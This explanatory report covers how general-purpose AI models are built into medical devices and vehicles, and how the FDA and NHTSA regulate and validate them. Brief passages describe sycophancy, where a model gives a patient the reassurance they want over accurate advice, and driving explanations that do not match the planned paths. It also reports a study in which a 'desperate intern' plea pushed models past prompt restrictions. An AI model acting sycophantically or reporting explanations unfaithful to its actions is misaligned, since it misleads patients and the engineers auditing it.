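# General-Purpose AI Models Inside Medical Devices and Vehicles: Who Validates Them and Who Regulates Them

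## How general-purpose models get into medical devices and cars

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can do many tasks and other companies can build it into many products. Examples include Google's Gemini, the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the Qwen models that the Chinese company Alibaba offers for download. Makers of medical devices and cars used to train their own narrower models for tasks such as outlining a tumor on a scan or detecting pedestrians. Some now start from a general-purpose model that another company trained and add what their product needs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the finished medical devices and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees the finished vehicles, both under laws that Congress first passed decades before such models existed.

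Regulators often call general-purpose models "foundation models." The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, uses the term for generative models, which produce new text, images or other content, if they can serve many tasks. In the agency's example, one foundation model could underlie both a program that finds tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report on the same biopsy. The training data are so large that the developers typically cannot know everything in them, and an answer to a medical question may draw on material that has little to do with medicine.

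Four parties are involved. The model developer trains the general-purpose model and usually controls its updates. The product maker sells the finished device or vehicle and answers to the regulator for it. A hospital or a fleet operator, such as a robotaxi company, deploys the product. The user is the patient, clinician, driver or passenger. One company may fill several of these roles, but the FDA observed that the companies that build applications usually differ from those that develop foundation models. It also observed that developers do not generally intend a foundation model as a medical device, so the company that knows the model best often has no medical product to submit to a regulator.

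### Four ways to adapt a model

The lightest method is a system prompt, a standing instruction in ordinary language that the product maker places before the user's input. It doesn't change the model itself, and engineers can rewrite it in minutes, but the model follows it only as reliably as its training to follow instructions allows. Driving models have system prompts too. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the text prompt for *Alpamayo*, a family of driving models from the chip company NVIDIA, as having two parts, a system prompt that sets the identity the model assumes and a user prompt.

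With retrieval, ordinary search software looks through documents that the product maker has chosen and copies the passages that fit the question into the prompt. The model then composes its answer from them. A hospital might supply its own discharge instructions this way. Retrieval keeps answers current without new training, but it does not guarantee that the answer follows the passage, and a badly chosen passage can lead to a fluent wrong answer.

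Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The product maker continues training it on a smaller set of examples from the intended task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure rates the model's own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model keeps most of its earlier abilities, including unwanted ones, and fine-tuning can also change other behavior unintentionally.

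The last method is to surround the model with conventional code whose fixed rules engineers write by hand. Such code might block the display of an insulin dose above a set limit, or reject a planned path that crosses a curb. The newest Alpamayo model can output short statements of intent, such as "yield" or "change lanes". According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a conventional route planner can then take these as input. Engineers know how to test this layer, but it catches only the faults they foresaw when writing it.

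### Hosted models and local copies

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. One NVIDIA model discussed below has 8,767,123,696 weights. Training sets these numbers, and an inspector cannot read rules from them as one can from code. Who holds the file matters a great deal. The developer can keep it on its own servers and answer requests that the product sends over the internet, or the product maker can run its own copy.

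| | On the developer's servers | Product maker's own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can examine the weights | The developer | The product maker, as well as the developer |
| Who handles what users enter | The developer and the product maker, within the limits of their contract | The product maker and any cloud company it hires |
| Who can freeze the model | The developer; a product maker may choose a dated version while it stays on offer | The product maker, for as long as it likes |
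| Who can change the model | The developer; sometimes the product maker, through a fine-tuning service | The product maker |

A device that calls a hosted model can therefore start behaving differently even though its maker has changed nothing. The FDA had this in mind when it noted that generative products may rely on models meant to change "rapidly and often".

A local copy removes that worry. NVIDIA has released its Alpamayo models for commercial use under a license that covers fine-tuning, derivative models and redistribution, so a carmaker can adapt one on its own computers and keep its fleet data to itself. But NVIDIA keeps the training corpus private, so the carmaker can test the model but can't check what it was trained on. A local copy also doesn't update automatically. If the developer finds a fault and publishes a better version, the product maker has to notice it, install it and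 test again.

### Four routes to the patient and the road

The shortest route is for someone with a rash or a puzzling laboratory result to type a question into a public chatbot such as ChatGPT. In ChatGPT's case, OpenAI both develops the model and makes the product. No device company or hospital is involved, and the user decides to use a general product for a medical purpose.

Another route is for a company to build an application for a stated medical purpose that passes the patient's or clinician's words to a general-purpose model. The FDA has noted that such a device may query models that are not themselves medical devices. RecovryAI's patient-facing clinical application, which uses generative AI, is probably the nearest public example, although the source that describes it does not identify the underlying model. In March 2026 the FDA gave the application "breakthrough" designation, which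 speeds a maker's dealings with the agency but does not permit sales. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports the designation and adds that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative device by June 2026, which seems to conflict with the clearance of a device called UpDoc in December 2025. Such products are harder to test than conventional devices, which receive data in a fixed format, because a medical chatbot can receive vital signs, laboratory values and a rambling history all at once, in a combination that never came up during development.

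The simplest case in cars is the voice assistant. Tesla began installing Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in new cars on July 12, 2025. xAI processed the conversations, and Grok could not control any vehicle function at launch (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk's latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*).

The last route uses a descendant of a general-purpose model to drive the vehicle. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. In *EMMA* (2024), a research project at the robotaxi company Waymo, engineers recast driving as a series of questions for Gemini. The model took in camera images and output the planned path, the surrounding objects and the road layout as plain text.

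The architecture in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) relies less heavily on Gemini. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, the "Driving VLM", is a vision-language model for rare scenes that require knowledge of the world. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both components feeding a "world decoder", which produces the driving actions and predictions about other road users. The phrase "trained using Gemini" doesn't specify whether the Driving VLM began as a copy of Gemini's weights or learned from Gemini's outputs. Waymo and Google share a parent company, Alphabet, so Waymo at least has access to the model's developer.

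The chain is longer for NVIDIA, which supplies other companies. Its Alpamayo 1.5 began as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's general vision-language model. NVIDIA trained that model further on video and questions about space, time and physics, and published the result with a model card (a short technical description that accompanies a released model) titled *Cosmos Reason2 8B*. It then added a driving component and driving data to make Alpamayo 1.5. *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) reports that the previous generation's 7-billion-parameter model also began as a Qwen model, and *Cosmos 3*, on the family behind the latest Alpamayo, reports starting from the weights of an existing vision-language model.

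*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA adapted a general vision-language model for driving. Such models usually process images one at a time, but a car has six to ten cameras and needs to account for what happened over the last few moments. Writing out a path as text is also too slow and imprecise for steering. NVIDIA's engineers therefore compressed the camera input and added a separate decoder that produces 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. The decoder calculates these positions from acceleration and curvature values so that a vehicle could follow the path. The engineers trained the model first to output actions, then to imitate short explanations that tie each driving decision to something visible beforehand, and finally with reinforcement learning. In NVIDIA's simulations, the finished model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version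 that output only a path.

Customers' cars will run smaller models than the ones NVIDIA has published. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the model card for the current version, lists 34 billion parameters and a peak memory use of over 70 gigabytes in one test; the in-car computer that NVIDIA sells for the purpose has 64. The published models stay in the data center as "teachers". In a step called distillation, a car company trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs, then puts the student in the vehicle. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such students around late 2026 or early 2027. Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, reported in October 2026 that several European programs were building on NVIDIA's computers, with either Alpamayo software or the carmaker's own, and that none was yet a full commercial service.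 Published scores for Alpamayo are for the teacher, so nobody can assume that a student will match them.

Carmakers may accept such a long chain because broad training seems to help most with unusual situations that a fleet's own data rarely contain. NVIDIA reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is not a driving model, scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, against 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super.

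### Validation and the two agencies

Engineers separate two questions that everyday speech runs together. Verification checks a product against its written specification. Validation is showing with objective evidence that the finished product does what its users need in its intended use, meaning the purpose for which its maker offers it. Suppose the specification for a discharge assistant requires it to answer within three seconds and to display an emergency number whenever a patient mentions chest pain. A test team can verify both in an afternoon. Whether frightened patients at home, describing chest pain as "a tight feeling", end up calling for help is a matter for validation. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation" when they check a model on held-out data during training, a much narrower exercise.)

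Good results for the model on its own do not show that the finished system works. NVIDIA tells developers that building its model into a larger system requires further testing, with data from the specific use, of both the separate parts and the whole system. For generative devices, the FDA warned that a model's ability to take on diverse and new tasks can make the bounds of the intended use hard to confirm. Without those bounds, it is unclear what the evidence has to cover.

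The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, including software that meets the legal definition of a device. It sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers of Class II and III devices generally must submit evidence for FDA review before selling them. Most AI devices so far are Class II and were cleared through the 510(k) process, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since the first in 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

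NHTSA, part of the US Department of Transportation, issues federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are binding rules that set objective minimum performance requirements for things such as brakes and lights. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every applicable standard. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but it can test them afterward, investigate defects and require recalls. Many of the standards assumed a human driver. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) listed planned revisions to the rules on lighting, windshield wipers, defrosters and gear shifts, because these refer to a driver's position or to manual controls that some automated vehicles lack. In the same report, NHTSA describes its research on how to test the driving itself as still in progress, including an "introductory" study of AI techniques and ways to validate them.

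The maker runs most of the tests in both systems, but the systems differ in whether a government reviewer sees the results before the product reaches the public.

### What an alignment property is

An alignment property is a disposition that a model carries from one task to another, such as honesty, obedience to legitimate instructions, or behaving the same whether or not someone is testing it. Training produces these dispositions but aims at them only indirectly. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that developers mostly train generative models to imitate examples, as a proxy for what they actually want, and the resulting model may not behave as its users intend.

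A clinical example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. If a patient writes, "It's only heartburn, isn't it?", a model may have all the relevant knowledge about heart attacks, and show it on an exam question, but still give the reassurance the patient wants. If the model developed this tendency when it was trained as a general chatbot, it can still have it when used in a discharge assistant whose maker never checked for it.

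An Alpamayo driving model produces a written explanation with each path it plans, and NVIDIA presents these explanations as something engineers can audit for safety. Such an audit is of little use if the explanation reads "slowing for the pedestrian" while the planned path keeps the car at the same speed. NVIDIA's engineers used reinforcement learning to make the explanations match the paths, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 37% improvement in this agreement. That is a relative gain, so it does not show how often the two still disagree, and it applies to the teacher model, not the student that a carmaker would distill from it.

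## When FDA or NHTSA rules apply to a product that contains a model

A general-purpose model comes under FDA or NHTSA rules only as part of a medical device or a vehicle. Whether FDA rules apply depends mainly on the purpose for which the maker offers the product. It is usually much easier to tell whether NHTSA rules apply, because that depends mainly on whether the software is part of a vehicle.

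### The definition of a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component or accessory, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The definition excludes products that work mainly through chemical action or metabolism. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for outside advisers, gives the full definition. Software can be a device even if it has no hardware of its own.

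Most disputes are about a product's intended use, which an FDA regulation defines as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling. Claims and advertisements are the usual evidence, but the agency may also consider the product's design and how the company distributes it. A company's knowledge that customers use its product for an unadvertised purpose can count too. Since 2021, however, the FDA won't infer a new intended use solely because a company knows that clinicians use an already authorized or exempt device in an unadvertised way. This limit protects the maker of a cleared scanner, but it may not protect the developer of a chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed.

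A company with a new AI product has to determine whether the product's intended use fits the definition of a medical device, then whether Congress excluded that kind of software anyway, and finally whether the FDA enforces its requirements against such products.

Congress wrote the exclusions into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service lists exclusions for software that provides administrative support to a health care facility, encourages a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, serves as electronic patient records, or stores, transfers or displays certain data and results. A model that books a clinic's appointments therefore doesn't need FDA authorization. The act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians choose tests, diagnoses or treatments.

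Under "enforcement discretion", the FDA announces that it does not intend to enforce the requirements for a product, even though the product may legally be a device. This gives a maker less assurance than a statutory exclusion, which lasts until Congress changes the law. The FDA can withdraw its discretion by revising a guidance document, which doesn't bind the agency anyway.

### Software that advises clinicians

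In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency interprets the four conditions that Congress set for decision support. Software stays outside the device definition only if it meets all of them:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines.
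- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The rule on images matters more now that many general-purpose models accept photographs as well as text. The FDA treats an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose. An assistant that suggests causes from a doctor's typed description of a rash could therefore fall outside the device definition, then become a device when its maker lets the doctor upload a phone picture. The FDA draws a similar line for measurements, treating one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information and a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern.

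This exclusion does not cover advice to patients or caregivers. A discharge assistant that tells patients which symptoms need urgent care is a device, although under other policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software.

The requirement of independent review is probably the hardest to meet for a product built on someone else's model. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, even if the software is proprietary. The maker can describe its own tests and the guidelines its retrieval system searches, but usually not the model developer's training data. In one of the agency's examples, software for kidney failure shows the doctor the practice guideline and how the patient's details match it. A model with retrieval can produce a display that looks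 the same, but the doctor would have to check that the cited passage supports the recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions fails this condition whatever it displays, because a clinician has no time to review anything. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions, which grows under time pressure. Congress also provided that software meeting all four conditions can still lose the exclusion if it fits the criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class, or if the health secretary, after notice and comment, issues a final order finding that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

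### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidances on decision support and on general wellness products. It replaced the decision support guidance again on January 29. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called it unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without seeking public comment.

The FDA's main change on decision support is that it now exercises enforcement discretion for software that gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's example is a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that gave a clinician one specific output instead of a list of options was a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s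 Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's client note, records complaints that such conditions went beyond the statute and held back useful products.

The FDA's new position is still narrow. A tool may predict a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but the FDA still intends to oversee a tool as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A tool may sort patients with chronic back pain into a care pathway, but not patients with acute pain after an injury. Gonzalez and Newberger found the new position somewhat confusing because the guidance still states that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the condition on recommendations. The position also suits fixed rules better than language models. The maker of a rule-based tool can check whether each rule leaves only one appropriate option, but the maker of a product built on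 a general-purpose model has to show this for answers that nobody has seen yet.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that claim only to support general health or healthy habits. Such a product may, for example, link a healthy lifestyle to living well with type 2 diabetes. The new version explicitly includes noninvasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose, if their outputs are used only for wellness and the maker has validated any values that mimic clinical ones. The policy doesn't cover a product whose labeling, advertising, interface or functionality includes diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance or prompts for specific clinical action. A covered product may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

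An ordinary wellness app displays only messages its maker wrote, so the maker can check them against these limits. A sleep app with a general-purpose model might suggest sleep apnea when a user asks why they wake up gasping. The guidance has no example like this, but it counts functionality as well as advertising, so careful marketing alone is unlikely to keep the app outside FDA's device rules.

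The same model could power all of the following products:

| Product | Likely position under FDA rules | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot for writing, coding and general questions | Outside | The developer offers it for no medical purpose |
| Assistant that drafts a clinic's billing letters | Outside | Administrative support |
| Tool that shows a doctor the guideline treatments for heart failure, with sources | Outside if it meets all four conditions | The doctor can review the basis |
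| The same tool, also reading the patient's heart tracing | Device | It analyzes a pattern |
| Tool that warns a doctor of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Assistant that tells discharged patients which symptoms need urgent care | Device | The user is a patient |
| Sleep coach that tracks bedtimes and suggests routines | Outside, or a device that the FDA leaves alone | Lifestyle purpose and low risk |

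### The chatbot that makes no medical claim

Most medical use of general-purpose models probably falls in the top row of the table. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that these models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for health decisions anyway. If a device company puts the same model into a product labeled for managing depression, that product is a medical device, while the general-purpose chatbot stays in the top row.

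So far the FDA has mostly not addressed general-purpose chatbots. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair opened a meeting on mental health by excluding broadly available generative tools from the discussion. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its web page says that the paper sets no policy and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal authority. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticized the paper for leaving open which generative functions are devices.

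### Can a prompt keep a model outside?

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether a maker of decision support could avoid regulation by telling the model to behave like an unregulated tool. The test used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The prompt told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorization, and must therefore support the professional's judgment and give no specific directive, especially in an emergency.

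The researchers then asked for advice, first on preventive care and then on an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model, for a total of 25 answers per model to each kind of request. In a second round, they added 48 examples of device and non-device software copied from FDA guidance.

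Both models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the rules, though Llama-3 sometimes displayed a device-like answer before replacing it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. The 48 examples did not change these overall rates. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 gave device-like advice 80% of the time with the short prompt, and Llama-3 did so 36% of the time. With the examples, GPT-4's rate fell to 68% and Llama-3's rose to 76%.

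These percentages describe two models from 2024 and two ways of writing a prompt, so they can't be applied to current models. The study used the 2022 guidance, but the 2026 version still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, so similar answers would cause the same legal problem today.

It is less clear that the models did anything wrong. Telling a bystander to give naloxone for an opioid overdose breaks the rule in the prompt, but it is correct advice. Weissman and colleagues note that the FDA has no category for decision support aimed at bystanders. They judged all the recommendations clinically appropriate, but their own table shows Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose. A maker that wants to stay outside the device definition has to suppress good emergency advice as well as bad, and a prompt did not reliably suppress either.

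### Claims or function

One view is that the FDA should keep judging products by what their makers claim. The statute refers to intent, and a company can control its claims and know before launch which rules apply. If capability alone made a product a device, any strong model would be a device for thousands of diseases, and its developer would have no particular use to validate. Weissman and colleagues favor considering authorization for "generalized" decision support, but concede that nobody knows the best way to assess such broad software. Industry wants to keep the current boundary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition. At the 2025 meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship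 problems, argued that existing rules already handle low-risk wellness products. He pointed to repeated notices telling users that Ash cannot diagnose.

The opposing view is that a product's label should not decide whether it is regulated, because the patient hears the same advice either way. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot that acts as a therapist should count as a regulated medical product. *AI in Medicine* (Martin and Peile, 2026) argues that the FDA should intervene on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, because its intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the FDA's advisers that the distinction between wellness and mental health products does not hold in practice, because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem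 to a crisis.

Disclaimers are weak evidence of a company's intent because it can easily add them, and they seem to be disappearing from model answers. EMARKETER reported on a comparison of model generations in which 26% of outputs from 2022 carried a medical disclaimer, compared with 1% in 2025. The researchers did not count simple advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the models may have been more cautious than these figures suggest.

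The two positions are closer in law than they sound, because the FDA's regulation already lets the agency infer intent from design and distribution. The argument from claims is strong when a developer trains a model on broad data and lets it answer whatever people type, since little of that points to medicine in particular. It weakens once the developer builds a separate health service, because the agency can infer a medical purpose from how the service is designed and promoted, whatever the terms of use state. The FDA could act on that without a new statute. Its reluctance so far looks more like a choice about priorities than a lack of power, although a court might disagree.

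### What counts as part of a car

NHTSA has little of this trouble at the threshold. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act defines a motor vehicle as one that runs on or is drawn by mechanical power and that its manufacturer built primarily for public roads, apart from vehicles that run only on rails. Motor vehicle equipment includes any system, part or component of the vehicle as originally manufactured. It also includes similar parts sold as replacements or improvements, and accessories or additions to the vehicle. Nothing in this depends on a safety purpose. A radio is equipment just as a brake is. (European law works differently and gives special weight to whether an AI system is a "safety component".)

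In September 2016 NHTSA published an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, confirming that it considers software to be motor vehicle equipment, including updates delivered after the sale. Equipment suppliers, as well as carmakers, can have a duty to report safety defects. NHTSA added that software connecting an outside device to the vehicle could also count as equipment in some circumstances. A dashboard assistant is clearly equipment, but there is some doubt about whether the model that composes its answers also counts if it runs in a remote data center. In many cases NHTSA can avoid the question by holding the carmaker responsible for how the installed feature performs.

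The harder question for NHTSA is whether a fault is a safety defect. The act defines a defect broadly, to include one in performance, construction, components or materials. A defect requires a recall only if it creates an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one, but NHTSA does not have to wait for an injury. Federal courts held in the 1970s that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, meaning more than a trivial number. Failures from foreseeable misuse by owners also count.

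That test was developed for wheels and steering parts, which either break or hold. A language model may carry out "clear the windshield" correctly a thousand times and then turn the defroster off because a passenger was talking. Every car with the same software has this weakness, but few drivers will ever trigger it. Investigators would have to decide what counts as one failure and how many failures are more than trivial. They would also have to reproduce the fault, which is difficult if the model responds differently to the same words.

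### Assistants in the cabin

At launch, Tesla's Grok assistant controlled nothing in the car, so a bad answer could affect safety only through the person who heard it. Tesla has since let it control some functions. The 2025 holiday update let drivers add a stop or change the route by voice, according to *马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The spring 2026 update added the wake phrase "Hey, Grok" and location-based reminders. In July 2026, Tesla announced that Grok would also make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate system and open the glovebox, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布2026年夏季软件更新，Grok拓展车控能力、导航记忆偏好路线等* (2026). By September, subscribers to the most expensive Grok plan could order food, manage their calendars and prepare work documents from the car, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free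 tasks* (2026).

For NHTSA, the consequences of an error matter more than the number of functions. A glovebox that stays shut is a nuisance, but a climate command that fogs the windshield on a highway could be a safety defect if it happened often enough. If Grok gives a passenger dangerous advice about chest pain, the definition of vehicle safety doesn't cover the harm, because it has nothing to do with a crash. FDA rules wouldn't normally apply either, because nobody offers Grok in a Tesla as a medical product.

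Distraction is the more common danger, and NHTSA planned three sets of voluntary guidelines on it. The first, issued in 2013, covers built-in displays and controls that drivers look at and touch. It recommends that drivers be able to complete a task with glances of no more than two seconds each and twelve seconds in total. The second, proposed in 2016, covers phones and other portable devices. The third was to cover voice interfaces, but NHTSA had not issued it by early 2025. The published limits are based on where a driver looks, so they barely apply to spoken conversation. A driver might dictate a work document without glancing away and still stop paying attention to the road.

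NHTSA can act on distraction even though it has no voice guideline. In December 2021 the agency opened a defect investigation into about 580,000 Teslas because people could play games on the center screen while the car was moving, and Tesla agreed to lock the games during driving. In the 2016 bulletin, NHTSA also warned that a partly automated driving system may be defective if it doesn't account for a distracted driver who must retake control. One foreseeable example is a driver dictating to Grok while Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers the car.

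Grok may also come to direct the driving. In June 2026 Musk predicted that drivers would be able to instruct Full Self-Driving through Grok in about three months. At the time, drivers could guide its turns only with the turn signal. The Chinese report gave the example of a driver asking the car to go to a hardware store and reverse into a space near the door. If an assistant that controls the car misunderstands "stop here", it could stop the car in a traffic lane, and NHTSA could investigate the language model's mistake as a vehicle failure.

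## Who must validate a model the product maker did not build

Once a product falls under FDA or NHTSA rules, the company that sells it is responsible for everything inside it, including parts that other companies made. Device makers have long bought batteries and operating systems under this arrangement, and carmakers buy many of a car's parts. It works well when the buyer can specify what a part must do, find out how it fails and learn of changes before they happen. The buyer of a general-purpose model may struggle to do any of these things.

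### Bought-in parts in medical devices

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2, 2026, governs how companies design and manufacture finished devices. It exempts companies that make only components, a term that includes software, though the FDA encourages them to follow the parts of the regulation that suit them. A model developer that only sells access to its model therefore doesn't have to run the quality system that its customers must run. Congress did not require this exemption, since the statutory definition of a device also covers components.

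It is unclear whether this exemption covers some companies. RT Medical describes a petition to the FDA about vision-language models in medical imaging. The petitioners ask whether a model is already a device if a company markets it expecting hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data.

The regulation incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies. Under its purchasing rules, the product maker must select suppliers by their ability to meet its requirements, write down what it is buying, and check what it receives to an extent that depends on the risk. Where applicable, the maker must also obtain a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before changing the purchased product in a way that affects those requirements. The standard counts services as products, so these rules also cover a model hosted on someone else's servers. But the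 duties fall on the maker, which can secure the supplier's cooperation only through a contract.

Even writing the specification is difficult. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticized the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices for not explaining how to write their design inputs, the requirements from which a maker derives its pass marks. A supplier cannot promise "gives safe answers to patients", and a buyer cannot check it on delivery, the way they can with a battery that must deliver a certain voltage for a certain number of hours.

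The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, first issued in 1999 and last revised in 2023, covers generally available software whose life cycle the device maker doesn't fully control. The maker should identify the exact version, explain what the software does in the device, test it and assess the consequences of a failure. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also recommends auditing the supplier's development methods. If the maker can't arrange an audit and a serious risk remains after it has added its own safeguards, the software may be unsuitable for the device.

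For a high-risk function, a product maker needs either a developer that opens its records or safeguards strong enough to make the model's failures tolerable. Safeguards seem more realistic for a small company. The UpDoc device seems to rely on them. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, describes the device as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol.

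IEC 62304, an FDA-recognized standard for medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for existing, generally available software that was not developed for use in the medical device. The term also covers older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose model fits the first description. The device maker must state what it needs the SOUP to do and record its title, manufacturer and version. If a failure could injure someone, the maker must also check any list of known faults the supplier has published for those that could contribute to a hazard.

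That last step works well for a database. If the list of known bugs includes a crash when a table grows past a certain size, an engineer can work out whether the device will ever have a table that large. The equivalent for a model is usually a warning that its answers may be inaccurate. That warning applies to every answer, so the engineer can't tell from it which patients or questions to worry about.

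### Carmakers and their suppliers

A carmaker certifies its own vehicles, but it may not issue a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect. It can rely on suppliers' test results as part of that care. Suppliers certify only equipment that has a federal standard of its own, such as tires, brake hoses and lamps. No such standard exists for a driving model, so its supplier does not certify it.

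The rules for defects are different. The law treats a safety defect in original equipment as a defect in the vehicle, which makes the carmaker responsible for the recall. If the same defective part is in several manufacturers' vehicles, NHTSA's reporting rule requires the supplier to report on the part and each carmaker to report on its vehicles. Each company must report within five working days after determining that the defect exists. NVIDIA could have this duty if it supplied the same faulty driving software to several carmakers. Alibaba seems less likely to have it, because it published a general model for anyone to download and did not sell a car part.

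Carmakers and suppliers divide the engineering work under international standards that NHTSA does not require them to use. The main one, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part for use in vehicles that the supplier hasn't seen. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements that follow from them. A maker of steering chips might assume, for example, that the rest of the system will react to a fault signal within 50 milliseconds. The carmaker must then check every assumption against the actual vehicle, and if one is wrong, the part or the vehicle has to change.

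A supplier could do this for a driving model by listing the cameras, speeds and weather it was designed for, and the separate software that must reject dangerous paths. But Alpamayo 1.5 began as Alibaba's Qwen model, whose developers were not designing a car part and so made no assumptions about a vehicle. Documentation that begins with NVIDIA's work leaves out whatever the model learned earlier.

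ISO 26262 also calls for a carmaker and its supplier to sign a development interface agreement, which sets out who performs each safety activity and which documents they exchange. A carmaker can negotiate one with NVIDIA, but when a model has been put online under an open license, there is usually no supplier to sign one.

ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still mistake a picture on the back of a truck for open road. Engineers have to look for conditions that trigger such errors, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Knowing the training data helps, because gaps in the data suggest where to look. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI and covers how developers select, label and check their data. A carmaker can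 apply it to driving data it collected itself, but not to a training corpus that NVIDIA or Alibaba keeps private.

### A discharge assistant on a hosted model

Suppose a small company sells hospitals an assistant that answers patients' questions after discharge. The assistant retrieves the hospital's instructions, adds them to the patient's message and sends both to a model running on its developer's servers. The assistant is a medical device, so the company has to assemble the evidence for it.

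| Evidence | Who holds it | What the company can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model developer | A general description |
| Known failures | The developer, apart from those the company finds itself | Published limitations, rarely specific to its patients |
| Test results | The developer for the model, the company for the assistant | Published scores, plus whatever it tests itself |
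| Version history | The developer | Version names, release dates and retirement notices, but seldom a full account of what changed |
| Incident logs | The company for its own patients, the developer for signs of trouble across all customers | Its own logs, unless a contract gives it more |

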